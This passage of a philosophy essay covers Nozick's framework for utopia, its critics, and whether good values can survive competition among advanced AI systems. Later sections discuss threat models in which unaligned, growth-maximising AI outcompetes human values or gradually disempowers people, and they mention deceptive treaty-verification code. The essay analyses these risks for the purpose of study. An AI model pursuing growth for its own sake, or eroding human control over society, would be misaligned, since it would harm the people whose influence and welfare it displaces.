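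He accepts that a correct ideal can be a dangerous guide to action. For example, a surgeon ought to make an incision and sew it up, but should not make the incision if she is not going to sew it up. People therefore also need to work out what to do given that others will fall short of the ideal.

Estlund's argument is a good defence of ideals as standards for judging a society, but it gives much less support to a blueprint. Estlund points out that a school can require a teenager to arrive on time even if his parents can't make him do it. A planner is in the parents' position, because the plan fails if people don't do their part. The argument also doesn't answer Hayek, because a society might owe everyone a decent living even if nobody knows which arrangement of farms and factories would provide it.

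People can fill some of these gaps in knowledge by trying things out. Gaus compares the search for a better society to the way a manufacturer might divide its engineers' work, with most making small improvements while a few work on radical ideas. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright studied existing institutions that put part of an ideal into practice. One of his examples in *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010) is Mondragon, a federation of worker-owned cooperatives in the Basque Country that began in 1956 and employs tens of thousands of people. Another is the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, where residents' assemblies began helping to set the city budget in 1989.

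Mondragon is good evidence that firms can be large, competitive and mostly owned by their workers, but weaker evidence about an economy made up entirely of them. It buys and sells in ordinary markets, and when its appliance maker Fagor went bankrupt in 2013, other cooperatives took in many of the workers. Nobody knows whether they could do that if most cooperatives in a country were in trouble at once. The theory of the second best implies that an institution that works well among today's institutions might work better or worse after the others change. A country could find out by helping more cooperatives to start and watching what happens to them in the next recession.

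## Would a framework of many communities escape both objections?

One way to learn which societies work is to let people try many at once. In the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick proposed that any group should be free to build the community it believes in, as long as nobody has to join or stay. This seems to meet both objections, because nobody imposes a design on unwilling people and a central authority stops the communities from conquering one another.

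### Imagining worlds and leaving them

Nozick began with a thought experiment. Suppose you could create any world you can imagine, including its people, and live there. Everyone you create has the same power, so anyone who dislikes your world can imagine a better one and move to it. Nozick called a world stable if nobody in it can imagine another world they would rather live in and believe would last.

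You could not be a tyrant in a stable world, because your subjects would leave for an identical world without you. Competition would also protect you from a bad bargain. Suppose your presence is worth 10 to each of several communities. If one offers you 6, another gains by offering 8, and the bidding continues until you get close to 10. No community will offer more than 10, because it would then lose by admitting you. The members of a world can still share everything equally, but only if they all agree to it, since anyone who disagrees will leave.

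Nozick added a rule to stop you from filling your imagined world with contented slaves. The rule forbids imagining people whose strongest wish is to live in your world, or giving them a past that you know will produce that wish.

Nozick listed several dozen people, including Buddha, Frank Sinatra and the anarchist Emma Goldman, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for them all. He thought not, and concluded that "utopia will consist of utopias". In the real world, this means a wide range of communities that people can join if the members admit them, and leave if they wish. A community may ban private property or certain books, and require members to obey the ban or leave. The framework is the set of rules that stops anyone from forcing a way of life on others. He thought it was equivalent to the minimal state, which only protects people from violence, theft and fraud, and enforces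 contracts.

### Filtering instead of designing

Nozick contrasted two ways of finding a good society. People can design one, by thinking hard about what would be best and then building it, or they can filter, by starting with many candidates and removing the bad ones. To show the weakness of design, he imagined cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and he thought our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us.

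Under the framework, people filter communities by leaving the ones they dislike. This takes less knowledge than design, because people can recognise a bad society by living in it even if they could not have described a good one beforehand. Later founders can copy what worked. They can also revive a failed idea if conditions have changed, whereas a mutation lost in evolution can't easily be recovered. Each community may still follow a blueprint, but a bad blueprint harms far fewer people if everyone living under it can leave.

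This largely answers Hayek and Gaus, who doubted that anyone knows enough to redesign a whole society. But Nozick's filter removes communities that people don't want to live in, while the struggle for power that Schmookler described removes those that can't defend themselves. If both operate together, the most popular community in a region may be the first to disappear if it can't defend itself.

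### Two meanings of stability

Nozick knew that the real world differs from his model. We can't create the neighbours we would like, so a community may find too few members to survive. Learning about other places and moving there takes time and money, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. In the model, one world can affect another only by attracting its members, but real communities affect one another in other ways too, so they need foreign relations and defence.

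In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader examines how some of these differences affect the idea of stability. (He is not the sociologist of the same surname who traced modern communes.) Suppose Anna values life in her village at 60 and life in another at 70, but counts the move itself as a loss of 15. She stays, and her village looks stable even though she would rather live elsewhere. It could also look stable because guards at the gate kept people from leaving. Bader concludes that stability shows a community to be best for its members only if they would stay when moving involved no loss and nobody was forcing them to stay.

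Stability in this sense is very different from external stability. The island commune could pass Bader's test and still fall to the mainland's soldiers, while a police state that fails the test might repel every invader. Nozick's model therefore gives no reason to expect a good community to survive its neighbours, and the communities depend on whoever enforces the framework to protect them.

Bader's test also makes it harder to defend a state as small as Nozick's. Bader thinks a larger state might sometimes do more to help people reach the communities they prefer, for example by making it cheaper to move. It might also help when three hundred people would each move to a new village if the others did, but nobody wants to go first. Such help is not always worth what it costs. If the government gave Anna 6 towards her move, she would go, but taxpayers would lose 6 so that she could gain 1. A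 new road that made moving cheaper for everyone might be a better use of the money.

### Utopians who want everyone to join

Nozick distinguished three kinds of utopians. Existential utopians want their kind of community to exist for those who choose it, so they can support the framework wholeheartedly. Missionary utopians hope that everyone will join theirs but rely on persuasion, so they can support the framework too, though they won't admire the variety it allows. Imperialistic utopians are willing to force everyone into one pattern, and they will oppose the framework as long as anyone disagrees with them.

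Some critics object that a framework that excludes imperialists is not neutral. Bader replies that it excludes imperialist behaviour, not imperialist communities. Suppose a sect believes that everyone on earth should rise at four to pray. Its members can live by this rule in their own village and preach it elsewhere, but they can't force other villages to follow it. Bader argues that people's wishes about their own communities can, in principle, all be satisfied together, while two sects that each want to rule the whole country can't both succeed. If utopia has to be best for everyone in it, he argues, only people's wishes about their own communities can count.

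This argument will not persuade imperialists, who don't think a utopia has to satisfy everyone. Borders, in *Subversive Innovation*, speculates that most people who care about politics are imperialistic utopians, even in the United States. His evidence is anecdotal, and the label is unfair to some of these people. Someone who wants to stop the next village from beating its children is trying to impose a rule on others, but may be right to.

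### Who guards the framework?

Nozick wanted a central authority to prevent invasions, settle disputes between communities and protect each person's right to leave. Like Schmookler's wider political order, such an authority could itself become an aggressor. Nozick called controlling such power a difficult and important problem, but said he had nothing special to add to what others had written about federations and checks and balances.

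Kukathas (2012), who prefers anarchy, argues in *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia* that Nozick's state would damage the variety it is supposed to protect. It would have to collect taxes, which could ruin a community that produces little more than it uses, such as a monastery that grows its own food. It would also have to decide how easy leaving should be. For example, strict communities would keep more members if the state let them demand a year's notice. Kukathas thinks a state "will never be merely a framework", because it has interests of its own and enough force to reshape society to suit them.

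Friedman, in *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, answers that Nozick was defending an ideal state with limited powers, so the behaviour of real states doesn't refute him. This may save Nozick's claim that such a state would be legitimate, but it gives no reason to think the state would stay within its limits. Friedman also points out that places without a state have been violent and chaotic. That is a stronger reply to Kukathas, since communities with no common protector are again in the situation Schmookler's parable describes.

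Giving the authority fewer tasks might make it less dangerous. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a world body called UniGov can overrule small nations only to ensure that people can leave them. But to know whether people were really free to leave, UniGov might have to inspect schools, debts and police cells everywhere. Its mandate also leaves a gap, because a nation could let its people leave and still invade its neighbour.

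The communities could try to protect the framework themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* considers the objection that unrestricted competition would be more informative, because it would show which communities can resist imperialists. One answer is that the framework lets individuals learn which communities suit them while peaceful communities learn how to defend the framework together. However, learning to defend the framework is riskier, because a failed alliance could end every experiment at once, whereas the members of a failed commune lose a few years.

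Existing states are a more immediate problem for founders, because even a community with willing members can depend on a government that opposes it. Borders recommends carving out niches within states, and one of his examples is Próspera, a zone in Honduras with its own business rules. In 2022 the Honduran congress repealed the law that had allowed such zones, and in 2024 the country's Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional.

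### Can the framework excuse bad means?

Nozick's framework removes one of the main reasons for repression that Popper feared, because nobody has to keep a whole society moving towards a single goal. But people could treat the framework itself as an ideal end. Bader points out that a government whose only aim was for everyone to prefer their own community could succeed by killing the discontented, since only the preferences of existing people would count, or by brainwashing them. It could also force people into a community, provided they came to like it.

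Even a government that only wanted to get close to this goal might use force. Suppose a village of 100 people would collapse without its only doctor, and she wants to leave. Making her stay would give 99 people the community they want, while letting her go might give only her the one she wants, so a government that tried to satisfy as many people as possible would make her stay.

Nozick would forbid this, because he argued earlier in the book that nobody may violate individuals' rights for the sake of a better result. But he wanted the chapter on utopia to support the minimal state without relying on those rights, and Bader concludes that the chapter's argument can't do so by itself. To escape the ends-and-means objection, the framework needs a separate rule about what nobody may do to the doctor, just as one was needed for the innocent newspaper editor.

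Nozick also left open how people would get from existing states to the framework. He did not assume that those with unjust privileges would give them up peacefully. He declined to discuss what others might do if they refused, because he thought readers would hardly be interested until they accepted the framework. Anyone who accepts it and meets resistance faces the same choices about force as other revolutionaries.

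### Growing without force

One community can replace all the others without breaking any of Nozick's rules. It might persuade their members to join, or it might have more children than they do. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* gives the Amish as an example of people who choose an unusual way of life. The Amish population in North America has been doubling about every twenty years.

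Suppose a strict community starts with 1,000 of a country's million people and grows at that rate, while the rest of the population stays the same size. It will outnumber everyone else in about 200 years. If a fifth of its people leave every twenty years and join the rest, that will take about 340 years. If half leave, the community never grows. Its future therefore depends heavily on whether its young people know about other ways of life and can afford them.

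Nozick would accept a single pattern of life if everyone freely chose it. But one community could include most of the population long before everyone had joined, and its members might then vote to abolish the right to leave. Nozick thought the framework should stay voluntary and that nobody may sign away another person's freedom. But if the central authority answers to the voters, the minority would have to rely on their opponents to uphold those principles.

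Small communities can also disappear because too few people want them. In 1978 Nozick used the kibbutz to estimate how many people would choose socialism if they had a reasonably attractive alternative. His figure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was about 6 per cent of Israeli adults. Communities that appeal to fewer people are harder to fill. If a community needs 500 members and one person in 10,000 wants to live there, its founders must be able to reach five million people. The framework can't guarantee that any particular utopia will last, because it works by letting people leave some communities for others.

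### Walls with gates

In 2020 the economist Robin Hanson divided the problem of utopia into a garden, a wall and a world. The garden is the life people share inside. The world is everything outside, where others try to coordinate on a larger scale and often fail. The wall is how a utopia deals with outsiders who may not share its values. Hanson thought utopias with very different gardens could use similar walls. For example, the islanders could agree to pay a mainland engineer only if the new sea wall survives the winter. They would not need to judge her methods or share her beliefs. But somebody has to enforce such a contract, and it would not protect the islanders from a military attack.

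*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) builds on Hanson's division to describe how a world of many cultures could go wrong. Its two variables are how well each culture passes on its way of life and how easily people and ideas cross its borders.

| | Borders mostly closed | Borders mostly open |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures pass themselves on well | Sealed communities that nobody can leave | Many distinct communities with free movement |
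| Cultures pass themselves on badly | Stagnation, with nothing new from inside or outside | Takeover by one culture |

Ramsahoye writes about a future in which advanced AI could make both open and closed borders more dangerous. Personalised propaganda might help one culture win over all the others, while automated censors might screen every message that reaches a closed culture. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote part of the article, calls this the "symmetry problem", because defences against a takeover can also trap the people behind them. If the islanders' assembly jams mainland broadcasts to block propaganda, it also blocks news of better wages. Aggarwal thinks that the answer depends on whether defences can be selective, and that nobody yet knows whether they can.

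Selective defence would require somebody to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, and the leaders of a failing community have a strong incentive to call the mainland's honest advertisements propaganda. Ramsahoye would also regard one excellent worldwide culture as a loss, even if everyone wanted it, because other valuable cultures would never develop. Yet he objects to permanent variety too if it lets harmful cultures survive. To satisfy him, somebody would have to decide which cultures should survive, whereas Nozick wanted to leave that to each person's choice of where to live.

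Ramsahoye prefers voluntary cooperation, but he writes that if attack becomes easier than defence in the contest between cultures, other cultures would have to exclude expansionist ones or even eliminate them. He doesn't say what elimination would involve. Whoever held that power might treat a successful missionary as an invader, and would then be using an imperialist's methods to protect diversity.

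### Children, exit and money

Children do not choose the community they grow up in. Nozick thought someone had to make sure they learned about the alternatives, but he saw that a strict community might not want its young people to know of a sexually free one a hundred miles away. His rule against cheating makes this a serious problem. The rule forbids imagining people whose past was designed to make them want a particular world, but parents can raise their children in a way that has much the same effect. If the upbringing works, the children will grow up content and pass Bader's test.

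In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to keep their children in school after the eighth grade, when they were about 14. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because he thought the court should hear what the children wanted. More schooling would have given them more choices, but the parents feared it would destroy their community. A central authority has to take a side in such cases, even if its only aim is to protect the right to leave.

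An adult's right to leave one community does not include a right to enter another. In Nozick's model, no community admits a person who takes more from it than she gives, so someone whose care costs more than her work is worth may be free to leave but have nowhere to go. Nozick seems to have understood this difficulty. In a satirical story earlier in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, dissenters are told they may leave, but no settlement on Mars has lasted more than six months.

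People who leave may also have debts. Suppose the village paid for the doctor's training because she promised to work there for ten years. Bader notes that Nozick's theory of rights would let the village hold her to that promise, although by the utopian test she should be free to go as soon as she prefers another community. Requiring her to repay the village for her training would be a sensible compromise. Nozick also suggested that new members could sign contracts entitling them to compensation if the community later changed its character, which they could use to leave. That would help people who joined as adults more than people who were born there. Generous payments could also weaken communities that share property, as the history of the kibbutz suggests.

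Starting a community is even harder without money. Suppose land and houses for 100 families cost 10 million, or 100,000 per family. A family with 300,000 in savings can afford to try again if its first community fails, while a family with 5,000 can only join a community that others have built. The filter then mainly tests richer people's ideas, and some of their communities will survive because the members can cover the losses. Ramsahoye adds that existing states own most of the land, which leaves little room for new societies.

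Nozick's theory of property allows some correction. People may not claim unowned things if this leaves others worse off, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant roughly worse off than in a world where nobody owned natural resources, a standard so low that he thought market economies easily met it. He took past injustice more seriously. Since much property has a history of theft, conquest or slavery, he suggested that groups who had probably gained might have to pay taxes to compensate groups who had probably lost. The Moriori, for example, could have done little with a right to found new communities without some of the land they had lost. Nozick's minimal state might therefore have to begin as a larger one.

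## Can good values survive competition among advanced AI systems?

In Nozick's imagined worlds, people get good terms because communities compete for members. This works only while a person's presence is worth something to the other members. If AI systems come to do every job better and more cheaply than people, a community won't need another farmer or doctor, and communities that insist on human work may fall behind those that don't. Competition could put the same pressure on anything else that uses resources without adding to power, such as leisure, beauty or care for the weak.

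### What competition might select for

Robin Hanson worked out an early version of this worry for space settlement. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he imagined colonists who settle a star, build up its resources, and then launch "seeds" towards other stars. He assumed that nobody could enforce property rights over empty stars, so each would go to whoever arrived first.

Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives the journey, so the colony has two successors on average. Some colonists could accept fewer surviving seeds in exchange for speed, by leaving sooner or flying further between stops, and their descendants would pull ahead of everyone else's. Others could then go faster still, until only one seed per colony survived on average. Colonists who went any faster than that would die out. The colonists at the frontier would therefore be those who put everything into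 speed, whatever the first settlers wanted.

This result depends on colonists having different values, each colony deciding for itself, and enough generations passing for selection to work. *Space races* points out that if each journey covers a very long distance, there are few generations. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

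In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined people competing for work after copying their minds into computers, where they can replace parts of their thinking with better modules. Those who replace more of themselves get more work, until the economy consists of very capable systems that no longer experience anything. Bostrom's proposed remedy was a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a powerful AI system, and it could tax or ban ways of life that would otherwise take over. Like Wells's world state, it would leave people with nowhere else to go.

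In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the spread of farming as an example of competition determining how people live. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though probably few people would have chosen this in advance. Assadi calls a future shaped this way an evolutionary future. Such a future need not be bad, since the farmers' descendants eventually built hospitals, but we can't count on competition leading to similar benefits again.

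### Human labour and human values

In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk in San Francisco called *Can goodness compete?* He expects human labour to become hopelessly uncompetitive at almost every job in the long run, but he does not think human values must lose as well. When parents hire a guard to protect their children at night, the guard does the work, but it serves the parents' values and benefits the children. Similarly, AI systems could earn money for people and defend them, and people could live on the proceeds without doing any useful work.

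This requires AI systems that pursue what their owners want, a property researchers call alignment. Carlsmith asked what would still go wrong if the alignment problem were solved.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a firm needs workers. A government that relies on wage taxes loses a great deal if workers strike, while one that gets nearly all its revenue from a few AI companies can ignore them. The companies can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to reverse the change. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, since a firm that keeps its human managers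 may lose customers to one that replaces them with AI.

The best response is that people can keep their influence without working. Pensioners do no paid work, but they own property and vote, and politicians court them. Norway's government earns a lot from oil and still answers to its voters. If AI systems are aligned, they could also warn people who are losing influence and help them organise to keep it.

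This response is persuasive when applied to people who already have votes, savings and courts that protect both. Norway had a working democracy long before it found oil, while many undemocratic governments that became rich from oil have ignored their citizens. Workers and police officers also have personal reasons to want pensioners protected, because workers expect to retire and police officers have parents. A government with AI police and soldiers would have fewer reasons to respect anyone's savings. The response is therefore much stronger if people secure their rights before their labour loses its value.

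### Contests that an agreement could end

Carlsmith separates two kinds of competition that writers often treat as one. In an arms race, two countries build weapons because each fears the other, though both would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Both would gain from an agreement to stop, so the only difficulty is making one that holds.

That can still be very hard. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 and avoid fighting. But once the first country has its share, it is stronger, and the second has no guarantee against further demands.

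One proposal is for rivals to jointly build machines to enforce their treaties, but each side would have to trust the code. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest were asked to write nuclear inspection software that looked honest but secretly cheated. The winning program would accept an object as a warhead even if it held very little fissile material, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Technology may therefore make agreements easier to check and easier to evade.

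### Can people with good values copy their rivals?

Carlsmith thinks the harder problem is a rival with a built-in advantage. Many hopes for the future depend on there being no such rival. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) named this idea and considered the claim that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of humans of similar size has a strategy that works about as well. The name comes from a proof about board games in which one player can "steal" the other's winning strategy.

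Carl Shulman had already made this kind of argument about Hanson's race on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagined Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with happy people, competing with Locusts, who want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed if they wait to create happy lives until there is little left to claim. Their probes must carry extra instructions about what to do in the end, but the probes already need a lot of data and machinery. Shulman suggested that the extra weight might slow them by one part in a trillion, which would leave them a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years.

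The race can't go on long enough for a gap that small to matter, because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach. Computers can also compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors, which makes it much harder for a probe's goals to mutate than for an animal's genes. A commenter who signed as Robin, evidently Hanson, agreed with the conclusion but said it required a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

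Carlsmith's main example of how this can fail also involves locusts. Suppose that burning everything in a galaxy gets the next wave of probes to its destination 1 per cent faster. A locust-like agent will burn the galaxy because it has no other use for it. Anyone who wanted to live there would hesitate, and so would an AI that wanted to turn it into paperclips. After ten billion light-years, a 1 per cent advantage is a lead of about 100 million light-years, which is enough to claim a vast number of galaxies first. The locusts also have no reason to sign a treaty against waste, since they want to burn resources.

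The size of the loss therefore depends mostly on how much speed an agent can buy by burning resources, and nobody knows. Shulman's Eudaimonians could burn some of the early galaxies too and save the later ones. Carlsmith lists several other ways in which good values might be a handicap:

- Some people refuse to lie, steal or break promises, while their rivals do whatever works.
- The most competitive strategy might itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny.
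- People who care about humans have to protect fragile bodies that a rival can threaten.
- A rival that doesn't mind if its values change over time saves the cost of keeping them fixed.
- Some values may be easier to persuade others of, whether or not they are better.
- Agents that rush ahead without much thought may win, even if they would regret it on reflection.

People can also lose because they care about what a war would destroy. Suppose two equally strong groups might fight over the future. A war has a 40 per cent chance of destroying everything, and otherwise each side is equally likely to win. The gentler group values its own victory at 100, its rival's rule at 60 and destruction at 0. Fighting is worth 48 to it on average, less than the 60 it gets from its rival's rule, so it gives way. The ruthless group values its own victory at 100 and every other outcome at 0. Fighting is worth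 30 to it on average and giving way is worth nothing, so it is willing to fight. The gentler group could also threaten to fight, but its rival would have little reason to believe it.

In a discussion below Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. He also thought that an AI that respects its owner's mistakes will do much worse than one that correctly understands the owner's goals and plans how to achieve them, especially if unaligned AIs can exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that the AI would work from what its owner would want on reflection, so it could still gather resources that the owner didn't know were useful. But he also worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time".

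Carlsmith admits that it is a little unfair to choose the rival after seeing the values it has to beat. Almost any set of values would lose to some rival. The threat to good values depends on whether anybody will create the particular agents that beat them. He suspects that competition itself tends to produce such agents, because those that come to want growth for its own sake have an advantage over those that want it only as a means.

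### When does a shrinking share matter?

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One group's wealth grows at 3 per cent a year and the other's at 2.5 per cent, because the second group spends more on living well. After 500 years the first group is about 11 times as wealthy as the second.

| Year | Slower group's wealth, as a multiple of its starting wealth | Its share of the total |
|---|---|---|
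| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 12 | 38% |
| 250 | 480 | 23% |
| 500 | 230,000 | 8% |

The slower group has lost most of its share of the world, but it is 230,000 times richer than when it started. If its members care about how well they live rather than their relative position, they have done extremely well. They may even have been right to spend more, since they had 500 years of better living that the other group gave up.

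If resources run out and total wealth stops growing, a group whose share keeps falling becomes poorer in absolute terms. Suppose growth has to stop when the two groups together have 1,000 times their original wealth. They reach that limit after about 250 years, when the slower group has 23 per cent of the total. If courts protect what each group owns, the shares can stay at that level indefinitely. But if the faster group keeps gaining at the same relative pace, for example by outbidding the other for land, the slower group will lose about two-thirds of its wealth over the next 250 years.

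If conquest is cheap, the faster group can take the rest much sooner. Suppose that after 500 years the slower group has 1 unit of wealth, of which it spends a tenth on defence, and the faster group has 11.4. If an attacker needs to spend only as much as the defender, the faster group can spend 0.1 to seize the remaining 0.9. If attacking costs twenty times as much as defending, it would have to spend 2 to seize the same 0.9, so it would not attack if its aim were to grow. This condition, in which holding resources is much cheaper than seizing them, is called defence dominance. It would not stop every attack, because the faster group could still afford to spend 2 and might do so if it hated its neighbour enough.

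### Evolution in a solved world

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks resources will run short even in the most optimistic future. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom described a "plastic" world where advanced technology gives people almost anything they want at once, and asked what would still give their lives a purpose. Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* that such a world probably wouldn't last, because natural selection would still operate in it. The first AI system that can copy itself and pass on a stable design will start a lineage, which will grow exponentially if its copies outnumber its losses. People may then find that many superintelligences want the same resources for other purposes.

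A population that grows exponentially soon outgrows the space it can reach, however large space is. Suppose it doubles every century while the region it can reach expands at nearly the speed of light. Between the 1,000th and the 2,000th year, the region's radius doubles, so its volume grows eightfold, while the population grows 1,024-fold.

Schwitzgebel notes that evolution often rewards cooperation and might favour loyalty, benevolence or artistic taste, so he does not predict that this competition will be hostile. But he guesses that a future without reproductive competition would be unstable, since a single fast-growing lineage would be enough to restart it. This seems hasty, because a new lineage needs energy and materials to copy itself. If its neighbours already own these and can defend them, it has to buy them or travel a very long way. His guess is most convincing where resources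 are unclaimed or easy to steal.

One reason to take slow selection seriously is that technology may eventually stop changing. Assadi argues that rapid change currently protects many uncompetitive practices, because what gives an advantage in one century may not in the next. Schmookler's warlike tribes might likewise have lost their advantage if the weapons that favoured them had kept going out of date. If every useful invention has been made, the same advantages can last for millions of years.

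Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, is more pessimistic than Schwitzgebel. In *How Likely Is a Far-Future Utopia?* (2014), he considers utopia unlikely by default, because competition tends to favour those who seek power and good intentions are hard to maintain over such long periods. He is especially concerned that digital minds might suffer on an enormous scale. If he is right, losing the competition could be worse than leaving the universe empty, and keeping a small share of it for good values might not make up for the suffering in the rest.

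### Would distance protect good societies?

Many people who are less worried expect space to favour defenders. The podcast host Rob Wiblin retells a detailed argument for this by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. It concerns two civilisations that each use the energy of every star in their own galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent.

Lasers would be the fastest weapon. A galaxy's worth of them, firing together, could deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But if the target is 2.5 million light-years away, the attacker sees where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can predict where a planet will be by then, but not where a randomly moving habitat will be.

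Missiles travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light could steer towards a moving target, but they would give the defender up to a quarter of a million years of warning. The defender can make them miss with a small push from a laser, which takes far less energy than launching them.

Invading ships would also have to slow down, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. In an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge adds that braking with magnetic sails would give off heat that would also reveal the ships.

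If this is right, a locust-like civilisation could take the galaxies it reached first but would gain little by attacking those that others had settled. Someone who thought defence dominance was 80 per cent likely, and that locusts would ruin everything without it, would expect to lose about a fifth of the value of the settled galaxies. That is a huge loss, but much smaller than one might expect from Hanson's model.

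However, the argument does not cover the period when good values may need protection most. As Wiblin stresses, it applies to mature civilisations that have spread out and prepared for an attack, whereas humans are all on or near one planet whose position is predictable. It also does not settle who wins the first race for territory, and a slightly faster locust will claim more of it. Distances within a single solar system are too short to give much warning of an attack. An article in Nautilus argues, from evolutionary biology and international relations theory, that settling space could make human annihilation more likely. That could be true in the early centuries even if Millidge is right about the distant future.

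Assadi compares defence dominance to the position of hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, who kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. The Moriori had the same protection until better ships were built. A civilisation that had reached the limits of technology would not face this risk, but it would need to be sure that it had reached them.

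### The dangers of restraint

Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong agreements between many powers, or a strong and lasting advantage for defenders. If all three must be missing for competition to take over, people can estimate the risk by multiplying their own probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of no world government, a 60 per cent chance of no strong agreements if there is no world government, and a 50 per cent chance of no lasting advantage for defenders if both are missing. The chance that all three are missing is then 21 per cent, which is the chance of an evolutionary future only if nothing else could stop one. Most people's figures would be little more than guesses, but to dismiss the danger they would have to be very confident that at least one of the three will come about.

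The first two remedies restrain competition, which Carlsmith also finds frightening. To stop locusts, an authority might ban the creation of agents with certain values, or limit reproduction, military power, new technology and the settlement of space. He compares such an authority to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. Supporters of such controls usually imagine wise ones, but they may get a tyranny, or an incompetent monopoly that prevents anyone from learning or trying something new. A world government could also stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no competitors.

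How much restraint is worthwhile depends on how bad a locust world would be. Carlsmith notes that locusts would probably be very intelligent, since they still have to build spaceships and solve new problems. If any sufficiently intelligent mind is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, but he doubts that kindness to the weak would. He thinks such a world could plausibly be terrible, which is reason enough not to leave competition unchecked. He concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on at least locust-like agents, despite the dangers of restraint.

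His conclusion is reasonable, and a ban on one kind of agent is much narrower than control over everything. But enforcing that ban might require inspecting every powerful computer, just as Alexander's UniGov might have to inspect every school and police cell. An inspector with that much access could also find every critic. If defence really does take far fewer resources than attack, the advantage that protects a good society from locusts would also make it hard for outsiders to remove a government that abused this power.

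## How should people plan for the long run when AI may transform society?

Anyone who wants to restrain competition among AI systems has to decide what kind of future they are protecting. They could describe an ideal society and aim straight for it. They could follow Popper's advice and deal with the most urgent dangers one by one, without a picture of where society should end up. Or they could aim for an intermediate position from which later generations would have a good chance of reaching an excellent future, whatever that turns out to be. The philosopher William MacAskill argues for the third approach in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls the intermediate position "viatopia", which he explains as "by way of this place".

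### MacAskill's case for a waystation

MacAskill objects to aiming at an ideal because people have been bad at recognising one. Writers since Plato have described societies they thought perfect, and many of these now look dreadful. He expects a utopia designed today to look just as bad to wiser descendants.

He has more sympathy for fixing problems one by one, but he thinks this will not be enough when superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field) arrives. People would then face many enormous problems at once and need a way to rank them. For example, they might speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down so that they have time to become safer and better at cooperating. Someone who looks only for the most urgent problem may choose the quick benefit and harm the long-term future.

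A teenager who has no idea what career she wants can still see that a good education will help. MacAskill thinks societies are in a similar position. He borrows Rawls's idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want, and suggests that societies have them too. His examples are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

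MacAskill adds what he calls a provisional list of conditions that would help a society steer its future. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. It should make decisions in ways that help people get as much as possible of what they value. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

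Some of these goods are less neutral than they seem. A Hutterite colony, for example, might lose its young people if they had more wealth and more encouragement to question their values. MacAskill could answer that Hutterites also want to avoid a nuclear war, which is a good defence of low risk as a shared aim but does little to defend abundance.

The gap between viatopia and piecemeal reform is also smaller than the essay suggests. Suppose a government could clear its backlog of court cases in a month by letting an AI system decide them. A reformer who sees only the backlog would do it. A viatopian would first ask whether people could take back control of the courts once the last experienced judges had retired. Popper would probably have asked the same question, since he wanted reforms that people could correct. MacAskill's approach adds most when several reforms are urgent and people can't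 do them all.

### Is viatopia itself utopian?

Popper's utopian planners have a fixed blueprint to protect, but viatopia leaves the final society open. Most of MacAskill's primary goods would still be useful if people changed their minds about which society they wanted, so planners would have less reason to silence anyone who proposed a different one. On these points, viatopia is not utopian in Popper's sense.

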